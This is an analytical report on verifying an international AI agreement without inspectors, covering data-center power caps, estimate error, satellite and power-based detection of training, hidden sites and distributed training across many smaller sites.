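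A cap on power capacity has the drawback of counting empty buildings. In July 2026, TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* reported that the Chinese AI developer Z.ai had finished a site of that size and was already operating part of it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*, China can put up a gigawatt building much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. Huawei's Horinger site has roughly 113,000 chips for 170 megawatts of IT power. At that ratio, a full gigawatt would take about 665,000 chips, or four-fifths of the 812,000 AI chips that Huawei shipped in 2025. China might reasonably object to a rule that treated a half-empty site as a full one. But if the cap ignored empty space, a country could fill its gigawatt buildings after leaving the agreement, as it could with empty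 warehouses under a freeze.

Purpose is the hardest of the four to check. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) relays a report that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, intends to use a planned site in Inner Mongolia for inference (running finished models for users) rather than training. That may well be true, but a treaty that exempted inference sites would depend on DeepSeek's word and on the company not changing its plans later.

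### What it would take to recognize training

Training leaves a trace in a site's electricity use. In each step of a large training run, the chips compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has no steady rhythm like this, because requests arrive and finish at different times. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) worked out how a verifier could use this difference to catch an operator who is training a model while claiming to run only inference.

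The difficulty is that the rhythm drifts as hardware overheats or slows down. Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that can follow a moving signal:

1. Divide five minutes of power readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure how far every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second stands out from the rest, on a logarithmic scale.
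3. Find the path through the frames with the highest score, which is the sum of those measurements minus one point for every step the path moves up or down in frequency.
4. Divide the score by the number of frames, and report training if the result is above a threshold.

In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that operators did not try to hide and wrongly flagged 1% of inference. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted substantially.

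Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of hiding training. Only large random changes in the amount of work per step helped much. The most effective version hid training in 73% of the five-minute windows, but after a full day the method had flagged 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In an experiment, training this way took 93% more computation to reach the same result. That model had only 30 million parameters, so the increase for a leading model could be quite different.

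All of this assumes a meter on the power supply of the building or the racks. The verifier must own the meter and choose its specifications, and the operator must not be able to tamper with it unnoticed. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A satellite that photographed the site every day would not measure power, and its images would be about 170,000 times less frequent than the minimum rate for readings. The method therefore needs equipment on site, which an agreement without inspectors rules out.

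Even with a meter, a verifier would have trouble enforcing a ban that covered only large training runs. The method detects a rhythm in the power draw but can't tell how large the run is, so small permitted runs would also trigger it, and some kinds of bulk inference could too. A battery between the chips and the meter could remove the signal completely, and operators have innocent reasons to install one, as SpaceX did at Colossus. The verifier would then need a meter on the battery or closer to the chips. Kimpson and colleagues have tested the method only on simulated data center power, because measurements from whole facilities are proprietary.

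### How far over the line a site must be

How far above 1 gigawatt an estimate must be before an observer can be confident that the site exceeds the cap follows from Epoch AI's figure that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Suppose that the errors are lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve. In a bell curve, 80% of cases lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle, so:

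- standard deviation = ln(1.4) ÷ 1.28 = 0.26
- estimate needed for 95% confidence = 1 GW × e^(1.645 × 0.263) = 1.54 GW
- estimate needed for 99% confidence = 1 GW × e^(2.326 × 0.263) = 1.84 GW

This table gives the chance that a site of a given true size produces an estimate above each of these levels:

| True IT power | Estimate above 1 GW | Above 1.54 GW | Above 1.84 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 GW | 20% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
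| 0.9 GW | 34% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 1.0 GW | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 1.2 GW | 76% | 17% | 5% |
| 1.5 GW | 94% | 46% | 22% |
| 2.0 GW | over 99% | 84% | 62% |
| 2.5 GW | over 99% | 97% | 88% |

A government that protested at every estimate above 1 GW would wrongly accuse a third of the sites built at 900 MW. If it protested only at estimates above 1.54 GW, it would miss about five out of six sites built at 1.2 GW. With ten sites exactly at the cap and independent errors in the estimates, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one wrongful accusation.

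In practice, a 1-gigawatt cap would stop sites of 2 or 2.5 gigawatts but do little about sites of 1.2 gigawatts. Negotiators would have to set the cap at about 420 megawatts, and protest when a site's estimated power exceeded 650 megawatts, to have a 95% chance of catching any site that reached 1 gigawatt and no more than a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a site exactly at the cap.

The calculation depends on several assumptions, and most of them are probably generous to the observer:

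- The errors have no overall bias and no unusually long tail. A bell curve does not describe mistakes like the misidentified cooling units at Fairwater Wisconsin well.
- The factor of 1.4 also holds in a closed country. If 80% of estimates there were only within a factor of 2, the observer would need 2.4 GW for 95% confidence and 3.5 GW for 99%.
- The prior is flat. Before making the estimate, the observer considers a site as likely to be between 0.5 and 1 GW as between 1 and 2 GW.

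The flat prior is the least realistic of these assumptions, because a cap would encourage companies to build just below it. Suppose the observer believes that nine in ten sites near the cap comply, with 950 megawatts each, and that one in ten violates it, with 1.5 gigawatts. An estimate of 1.54 GW would then make a violation only about 38% likely. Combining several kinds of evidence would help. With four independent estimates of equal quality, an average of 1.24 GW would be enough for 95% confidence in a violation under the original assumptions. But four analyses of the same fans with the same cooling model would not be independent.

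Negotiators could also define capacity by what observers can count, as SALT II did with missile types. The treaty would assign a value to each kind of cooling unit, for example 30 megawatts for a tower with two 5.5-meter fans like those at Google's Omaha site, and cap the total. A site with 34 such towers would then break a 1-gigawatt cap regardless of its actual power. This would settle most disputes about compliance, though not about how much computing the site contains. It would give manufacturers a reason to make towers that remove more heat per fan. The treaty would also need a separate rule for buildings like Amazon's that have no obvious fans outside.

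### Sites above 1 gigawatt and 100 megawatts

Epoch AI's late-November 2026 data cover 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, an average of about 160 megawatts. Only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle have estimates above 1 gigawatt.

For the lower threshold, the count below relies partly on Epoch AI's June table, which gives computing capacity. The count includes any site with about 150,000 H100-equivalents or more, because even the most efficient of the five largest sites would need about 120 megawatts to run that many. It also includes Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, which Epoch AI put at 237 megawatts in August 2024.

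| Country | Known sites above 1 GW | Known sites above 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | At least 19 |
| China | 0 | At least 3 |
| Malaysia | 0 | At least 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0 | 1 scheduled to open in December 2026 |

The three Chinese sites are Zhangbei at 169 megawatts, Horinger at 170, and VNET's site in Ulanqab at 221. The American number is a minimum and has surely risen since June.

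These counts reflect what researchers have found more than what exists. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30 to 79%. Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes the small number of Chinese sites to the limits of open sources. The table omits Z.ai's gigawatt site because the report of it did not disclose the location. Envision (2026), a Chinese energy company, announced in August that it had opened a campus in Ulanqab designed to eventually exceed 2 gigawatts.

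An observer could not yet prove by the 95% standard that any known site exceeds 1 gigawatt. With a flat prior, the chance that a site exceeds it is about 80% for Colossus 2 and 55% for New Carlisle. SpaceX's chip disclosures probably make the Colossus 2 estimate better than that. This will change if companies carry out their plans. Epoch AI projects that Fairwater Wisconsin will reach 2,263 megawatts by 2028, New Carlisle 1,925, Stargate New Mexico 1,750 and Meta's Hyperion 1,632. Estimates that high would all meet the 95% standard, and the two largest would pass 99%.

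### Whom each threshold would bind

A 1-gigawatt cap would mostly bind the United States. All of those projected sites are American, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projects that Stargate's seven US locations will exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, an average of about 1.3 gigawatts each. Epoch AI projects only 351 megawatts for Horinger in 2028. Unless Z.ai's and Envision's sites are as large as reported, China could accept the cap while giving up almost nothing, so American negotiators would want something in return.

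The cap would also have to bind countries that host American companies' computing. In its June table, Epoch AI projected that Stargate UAE would have 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would take about 1.6 gigawatts with current chips. The Emirati company G42 owns the site, and OpenAI is to use it. If the United Arab Emirates stayed outside the agreement, OpenAI could train there on a site that would be too large to be legal in the United States.

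Sites under the same power cap could have very different computing capacities. Per unit of power, Horinger has about 40% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, and Zhangbei about 16%. China could argue for a higher cap to compensate, and the United States could answer that better chips would close the gap without any change to the buildings.

A 100-megawatt cap would bind both the United States and China. An observer could be 95% confident that a site exceeded the cap if its estimated power was above 154 megawatts, and the estimates for all three known Chinese sites are above that level. But the cap would apply to at least 22 sites that the two countries have already built. Exempting these sites would preserve the American lead, as a freeze would, while including them would require both governments to shrink data centers that cost billions of dollars. If they agreed, the owners should have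 to remove cooling units rather than promise to leave them switched off, because an observer can count the units that remain.

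## Finding undeclared data centers

Cottier and Bye worked out the size of a campus at Horinger that they already knew about. A government checking an agreement without inspectors would also have to search a whole country for undeclared data centers. Finding a site can take years even when satellites are able to photograph it in great detail. American satellites missed the radar at Krasnoyarsk for about four years because nobody looked in the right place.

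The quality of a search depends mainly on its detection floor, the smallest undeclared site it reliably finds. A 10-megawatt data center can fit in about 2,000 square meters. That area covers 20 pixels in free Sentinel-2 images. At 50 centimeters per pixel it covers 8,000, which is ample, but one complete image of China at that resolution has about 38 trillion pixels. People can't look through that many, so a computer has to do the first pass.

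### False alarms among millions of buildings

A program that picks out data centers can make very few mistakes and still produce mostly false alarms, because almost every building it examines is something else. The United States has 5.9 million commercial buildings, according to the survey data in Parshall (2026), *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. Suppose that 20 of them are secret AI data centers, and that a program recognizes all 20 and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the others:

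- correct alarms = 20
- false alarms = 5,900,000 × 0.001 = 5,900
- chance that a flagged building is a secret data center = 20 ÷ 5,920 = 0.3%

For half the alarms to be correct, the program could flag no more than one innocent building in 295,000.

At ten minutes per building, checking all 5,920 flagged buildings in sharper images would take one analyst about 990 hours, or six months of work, which is feasible for an intelligence agency. A second automatic check with the same error rate would cut the false alarms to about six if its errors were independent of the first check's, but they usually wouldn't be. For example, a refrigerated warehouse has big cooling units on the roof and gives off heat day and night, so a visual check and a thermal check could both wrongly flag it.

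Comparing images over time helps more. Under a construction freeze, analysts can ignore every building that was already there on the cutoff date. If the country adds 1% to its buildings each year, the same program would produce 59 false alarms a year instead of 5,900. (Conversions like the factory that became Colossus 1 would get past this filter.)

Legal data centers are probably the false alarms that waste the most effort. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that satellites can tell AI data centers from others. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which was likely an undercount even then. They also cite a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines,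 some as large as 500 megawatts. Sharper images won't rule out these sites, because they have rows of fans and large power supplies, as AI data centers do.

A list of declared sites would solve much of this problem, since any large data center missing from the list would itself be a violation. The closest nuclear precedent works this way. Wasil and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency routinely uses satellite images to check states' declarations and plan inspections. But declarations and inspections both need the observed state's help.

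### Clymer's classifier

The main public evidence on how small a data center a satellite search can find comes from a program that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer released in 2025. The program sorts its inputs into data centers and everything else. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the 0.5-megawatt sites was a university cluster.

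Those four were also the only data centers below 10 megawatts in the sample, so the classifier missed every one that small. This is weak evidence of a general failure, because a classifier that found half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The largest of the four was 3.2 megawatts, so the test included no data centers between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The smallest data center a method like this can detect could be 5 megawatts as easily as 10.

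The perfect score above 10 megawatts is also hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many data centers it covers. A classifier that finds 90% of large sites would get a perfect score on ten of them 35% of the time, and on thirty of them 4% of the time. It would need 59 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that it finds at least 95% of them. Koopmanschap and Barten also do not report a false-alarm rate, which matters at least as much, by the calculation above.

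Clymer could only score the program on known data centers. No test of this kind can include the ones that nobody has noticed, which matter most and are presumably harder to recognize.

Koopmanschap and Barten list their reliance on a single analysis among the study's limitations, and note that an intelligence agency may do better than open research. Parshall also writes that satellites readily detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, but cites Koopmanschap and Barten, so this is not independent evidence. Nobody seems to have published a better classifier since. The Federation of American Scientists considers its visual signs reliable only from 50 to 100 megawatts. So 10 megawatts is a reasonable guess at the smallest ordinary site a good automated search could detect, but the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

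A search that depends on recognizing cooling equipment also gives little warning, because builders install that equipment late in construction.

### How the signs fade with size

Regardless of the classifier, there are physical reasons to expect that sites below around 10 megawatts will be hard to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten compared sites of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents, at roughly a kilowatt per H100-equivalent. The last two columns of the table show a separate calculation of how long each site would need for a training run if its chips ran at a third of their peak speed.

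| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Arrays of tall cooling towers, or large water-cooled chiller plants | 42 hours | 6 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | A few air-cooled chillers | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 6 months | 48 years |

At the largest of these sizes, the cooling looks out of place. Cooling towers of this kind only pay for themselves above 5 to 10 megawatts and are normally found at very large buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore call an array of towers beside a building of 2,000 square meters anomalous. A tower alone is weak evidence, though, because 3% of nearly six million buildings is still well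 over 100,000. The classifier or analyst has to detect far too much cooling for the building's size.

A site a tenth of that size needs no cooling towers, and its chillers are the same long boxes that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use. Central chillers serve 3% of American commercial buildings, about 177,000. A data center with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-meter container, and its cooling looks like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of commercial buildings, about 2.5 million. Aircraft and drones would take sharper pictures of the same equipment, but they would need permission to fly there.

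Thermal images could help find mid-sized data centers. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data center may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day, because its chips and cooling run continuously. Detecting this would take several thermal images of the same building in one day, and SatVu's first satellite could take only one.

Whether a floor of 10 megawatts is low enough depends on what the agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals for AI agreements with a hard ceiling on training runs, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A site right at the floor would need almost five years to exceed the highest ceiling, and might well be found before then. It would exceed the lowest, set in the draft treaty that borrows its wording from 1972, in under two days. Better chips shorten these times. With the chips used at Colossus 2, a site with 10 megawatts of IT power would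 have about 11,800 H100-equivalents, and the next generation will fit more into the same building. The calculation also assumes that the whole run takes place at one site, and training spread over many linked sites is a separate problem.

### Sites that someone means to hide

All of this concerns data centers that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although they expect sites near the upper end to be hard to conceal. They add that the subject is under-investigated. They give no probability, so their conclusion is best taken to mean that nobody has shown such sites to be impossible, not that there is evidence of any.

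An undeclared data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents would still matter, because it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 18 days. It would have less than a tenth of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, so it would not put a country in the lead while everyone else is building freely. It might do so under an agreement that held everyone else well below the site's capacity.

Negotiators would have to decide how much of this doubt to accept, and better images won't settle that question. An essay in War on the Rocks recalls the dispute over inspections that helped keep underground nuclear tests out of the 1963 test ban. Each side based the number of inspections it proposed on a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept, not on seismology. An AI agreement could likewise leave out everything below the detection floor. But a data center just below that floor can train a fairly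 capable model over several months, whereas a small underground test gave the side that cheated little advantage.

### What a public database leaves out

Epoch AI's database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, but for several reasons this does not mean that satellites miss half of all AI data centers.

The total comes from estimates of chip sales, so it includes chips wherever they are, but Epoch AI's database mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. Epoch AI works through the rest roughly in order of computing capacity and says that many sites below 100 megawatts are missing. It uses a lower threshold for sites outside the United States so that the list is not entirely American. A rack of H100s in an ordinary cloud data center that opened in 2019 would count toward the total but not toward the 46%, even if the owner had published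 the data center's address.

The share also depends on how much searching the researchers have done. Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in July that the sites Epoch AI had identified held 15% of the world's leading AI chips. The two percentages may not be calculated in the same way, and some of the difference must come from new data centers. But if much of it comes from more searching, then much of what was missing in July was missing because nobody had looked for it yet, not because it was hidden.

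Epoch AI's leads come mainly from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, so the 46% also doesn't measure how well satellites alone can find data centers. Epoch AI learned of the Goodnight data center in Texas, for instance, from the data company Aterio. If a lead gives only a city or county, the researchers search images of the area, and if that fails they go back to looking for documents, often permits, that give an address. This method suits a country with many local newspapers and online permit offices. An analyst studying a closed country would have far fewer leads and would have to rely much more on the kind of blind search that Clymer's program was meant for.

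The gap does matter in another way, because it is large enough to conceal a secret site. The listed sites have more than 15 gigawatts of IT power. If the missing ones need as much power for the same computing capacity, they total about 18 gigawatts, with a range of about 4 to 35 gigawatts based on the 90% confidence interval for coverage (30 to 79%). A secret copy of Colossus 2 would account for less than a tenth of the central estimate. The database therefore cannot show whether such a site exists.

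### Underground and underwater sites

An underground data center is easiest to notice during excavation, since less is visible from above afterwards. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction. Seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from underground machinery, but they have to be near the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspected site rather than to search for one. Placing sensors on another country's soil would also require an agreement that allows more than remote observation.

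Existing underwater data centers are small. The first phase of one off Shanghai was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026, and it is only partly submerged. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers how an observer could detect an underwater data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents. It would be easiest to detect during construction, because only 14 to 17 countries can build hulls for full-sized submarines, and only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, of which perhaps 20 to 30 are suitable for the power cables required. Satellites can monitor the shipyards and track the ships.

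Once an underwater data center was running, neither photographs nor radar would show it directly, and in most open coastal water it would warm the surface by less than the temperature naturally varies. Microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometers to detect it, which is inside territorial waters. Repair ships could still reveal the site. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and ships visiting the same patch of sea that often would attract attention. Teague and colleagues consider it much harder to break an agreement with underwater sites than with sites on land.

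### Evidence from beyond remote observation

A government looking for secret data centers would use other sources besides satellites. These could include chip sales records, informants, intercepted communications and electricity data, most of which go beyond remote observation.

Sales records are the best evidence of how many chips are unaccounted for in total. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in Epoch AI's data can be traced to the company that owns them. Another 1.1 million are somewhere in China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, and treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This limit seems too low, because a company whose purchases are fully documented could still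 keep some of its chips at an unknown location. Suppliers of other equipment may help find such sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, and the firms that deliver those have to know where to take them.

Informants are more likely to come forward from a big site than a small one because more people work there, so this evidence, like the visible signs, weakens as sites get smaller. Interception is the closest to remote observation, since a state can do some of it from outside the country. But it may not reveal much about training, because the heavy traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the building, and the traffic that leaves the site is modest and irregular.

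Inspectors could detect far smaller data centers with electricity data than with satellites. Parshall estimates that about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average, roughly what 16 H100s and their cooling need. Very few of the larger users draw nearly constant power day and night, as a data center does. In one set of meter readings, 6 of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts did so, compared with about 8 of 492,000 in a model of the national building stock. These results imply that inspectors would have between 8 and 3,700 such buildings to visit, which is manageable even at the high end.

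Utilities have already searched for hidden power use in a similar way. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 97 megawatts on average, at about 4,000 sites by Parshall's estimate. The utility BC Hydro compared the power flowing into each part of its network with the total on its customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. BC Hydro owned the network and could trust its own meters, but a foreign government would have to get the readings from the country it suspects of cheating.

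## Training spread over many smaller sites

A cap on site power does not limit how many sites a country can build below it. Developers can use several sites for one run through distributed training, in which chips in different places train one model and exchange updates over a network, so the cap does not limit how much computing a single run can use at once. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites a design with 23 data centers, 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber and 10 gigawatts of total power. Each data center would average about 435 megawatts, so all of them could comply with a 1-gigawatt cap while taking part in a run with ten times that much power.

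An agreement could instead cap the total for all of a country's sites. Analysts would add up their estimates, and some of the errors would cancel. With 20 equal sites and independent errors, the percentage error in the total would be less than a quarter of that for one site. A bias in the cooling model would not cancel, because it would affect every site. Small sites are a bigger problem because analysts may not find them. If analysts can't detect sites below 10 megawatts, a hundred sites just under that size would add almost a gigawatt of uncounted power.

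### Synchronous training across campuses

In an ordinary large run, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model. At every step, each group processes different data and calculates how to change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The groups then average their changes, and every copy makes the same update before the next step begins. This is called synchronous training, and it requires fast connections because all the groups have to wait for the average.

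Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long the exchanges would take over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. The example is a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters:

- data per update = 671 billion × 32 bits × 2 (out and back) = 43 terabits
- time per update = 43 terabits ÷ 60 megabits a second = about 8 days
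- 235,000 updates × 8 days = about 5,000 years

Companies use dedicated fiber instead. According to Lockwood's *Multicluster training*, Microsoft says the network between its AI data centers carries up to 400 terabits a second, nearly seven million times as fast as that home connection. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters on about 3,000 chips, first in one data center and then split between two about 1,000 kilometers apart. The split version ran at over 96% of the original speed, so distance slows training very little for a developer with good fiber.

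Google trained its first Gemini models synchronously across several data centers, and OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters to train GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. GPT-4.5 is probably the largest publicly known training run that a company has spread over several campuses, but companies rarely disclose where they train, so there may well have been larger ones by late 2026. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that the distances between the data centers are not public for either model, and that the United States has a large amount of unused fiber already in the ground. A company that leased some of this fiber could link two campuses without digging a trench that might show up in satellite images.

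### DiLoCo

Researchers at Google DeepMind published a method in 2023 that needs much less bandwidth. They called it DiLoCo, for distributed low-communication training, and it works like this:

1. Each group of chips starts with the same model and its own share of the data.
2. Each group trains alone for many steps, often 100 to 500, while the copies drift apart.
3. Each group sends the others the total change in its copy since the last exchange.
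4. The groups average these changes, update the shared model and start again from there.

With 500 steps between exchanges, the groups send a 500th as much data, and the developers found only a small loss in quality. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 32 cuts the data by another factor of eight. In the DeepSeek example, together these would reduce 5,000 years of exchanges to about 16 months. Later versions of DiLoCo send updates while the chips continue to compute, which can keep much of that time from delaying the training.

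The main weakness is that averaging copies that have drifted apart gives a worse result than updating a single copy, and the loss grows with the number of groups. According to Epoch AI, going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If that trend continued, 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation as a single site to get the same result, but nobody has tried anything close to 10,000.

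As of May 2026, the largest published run of this kind was the one that trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model from March 2026. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, reports about 20 participants with eight Nvidia B200 chips each. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) counts more than 70. The counts presumably differ because participants came and went. The run took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/200 of 10²⁶, and the model was about as good as one Meta released in 2023. In April, the same network was planning a trillion-parameter run, so there may be a new record by now.

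Training runs distributed over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for the largest runs of any kind. Epoch AI still doubts that they will catch up this decade, because start-ups and volunteers can't gather enough chips. That reason applies less to a government, which could order companies to hand over their chips.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version from Google that would suit a cheating government even better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and that it matched single-site training on standard tests. The method can mix chips of different generations, and the run continues if a site fails, so the other sites could carry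 on if inspectors found and closed one.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining because much of the work is generating attempts at tasks, which each site can do separately with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The start-up Prime Intellect collected such attempts from more than 800 machines to train its INTELLECT-2 model.

### What it costs to split a run

Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted the treaty that borrows its wording from 1972. The treaty would require governments to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Rahman built a simulator to estimate what it would cost to evade this rule with clusters of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer, connected by ordinary internet at 100 megabits a second.

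The simulated run may last 740 days. A very long run is pointless when technology is improving, because a developer who starts later with better chips and methods will finish first. At current rates of progress, the longest sensible run is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that the treaty would slow progress enough to make a two-year run worthwhile.

The simulator calculates how much of the chips' work is as useful as it would have been at one site:

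- useful compute = operations performed × η
- η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

The first factor, η_H, is the loss from exchanging updates rarely, usually 2 to 10%. Compressing the updates (η_comp) loses about 1%. Averaging copies that have drifted apart (η_rep) usually causes the largest loss and leaves 15 to 90% of the compute useful. The last factor, η_act, applies only when the developer splits one copy of the model across several groups.

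Sixteen chips have only enough memory for a fairly small model, so the developer has to train it on much more data than is efficient. The last column below also adjusts for this, showing how much compute a well-designed run at one site would need to train an equally good model.

| Target (FLOP) | Groups | Hardware cost | Equivalent run at one site (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
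| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

A run above the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore be cheap, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be very inefficient. The larger run would use about 75,000 H100s for two years, while the same chips in one building, at a third of their peak speed, could do it in about 23 days. The distributed run's model would be only as good as one from a well-designed run with a fifth of the compute, which is about how much Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 used. Better algorithms would make the model better than GPT-4. Rahman considers the memory adjustment too harsh for moderate amounts of extra data, since developers often train small models for longer to make them cheaper to run. But this run would use 51 times the efficient amount of data.

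The cost depends heavily on internet speed. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $2.8 billion at 10 megabits a second but only $13 million at 1 gigabit a second, and a government could easily provide faster links.

The estimates for large runs are uncertain because Rahman based the loss factors on experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters. The simulator also assumes an unlimited supply of new text. The simulated model has 180 billion parameters, so by the usual formula a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs at least 93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about six times what DeepSeek used for V3. A real developer would have to repeat text, which would make the model somewhat worse.

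If satellites are the only check, though, nobody needs to split a run into groups as small as 16 chips. Parshall, using a modified version of the simulator, also considers groups of 2,048 H100s, which draw about 3.3 megawatts each, well below a detection floor of 10 megawatts. One group could reach 10²⁶ FLOP within two years. Twelve could reach 10²⁷, the highest ceiling in any of the proposed agreements, in the same time, compared with ten if splitting the run did not reduce efficiency. Finishing the 10²⁷ run in four and a half months would take at least 65 groups.

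*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. A decade seems optimistic for an agreement without inspectors, since Parshall's figures are for chips that Nvidia launched in 2022.

### Tracking chips instead of data centers

Scher and Thiergart conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that verifiers should focus on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers.

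The first premise is that small clusters are enough. Twenty data centers with 5,000 H100s each could replace one with 100,000, and a government could afford to pay more for the run (30% more, as an illustration). Epoch AI's trend implies about 80% more computation for 20 groups using DiLoCo, while NVIDIA's test suggests very little extra with good fiber. A government could probably afford either, so the premise holds for a few dozen sites, but the evidence is much weaker for thousands.

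Scher and Thiergart also argue that each cluster would be hard to see. Five thousand H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and hundreds of existing data centers are large enough to house them. This fits what is known about searching for a single hidden site, although the detection floor is uncertain and could be above or below 6 megawatts. But hiding twenty sites is harder than hiding one. If each has a 5% chance of discovery and the chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that observers find at least one. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a disguise that worked at one site would probably work at the others, and analysts who saw through it at one site would know what to look for at the rest.

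The third premise is that chips are closer than data centers to what an agreement would regulate. In 2024, more than 80% of data center power went to uses other than AI, and some data centers run classified government networks that no state would open to foreigners. An inspector who did get in would look for AI chips anyway. These points are true, but they don't help an observer who has only satellites and can't see the chips inside a building.

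Fewer than 20 factories make AI chips, and satellites can photograph them, so limits on chip factories deserve separate consideration. But watching factories would not locate chips already sold. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. The 75,000 in Rahman's largest example would be about 0.5% of that.

The premises are sound enough to make a good case for tracking chips. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) points out that distributed training lets a country combine the chips it has but doesn't give it any more. At the start of 2026, Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents and the United States about 1.4 million, and linking Europe's data centers would not have changed that ratio. A limit on the number of chips would therefore still work if developers split their training runs across sites, whereas a cap on each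 site would not. But tracking chips requires registries, inspections or chips that report their own location, all of which need the observed state's cooperation.

### People, links and equipment

A common reply is that spreading a run over many sites gives people more chances to notice it. The strongest part of this argument concerns the workers the sites would need. Parshall estimates that a group of 16 chips needs a technician about once a year, so 4,706 groups would need about 13 visits a day, besides the work of electricians and internet installers. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) calls it "highly unlikely" that such an operation could stay secret.

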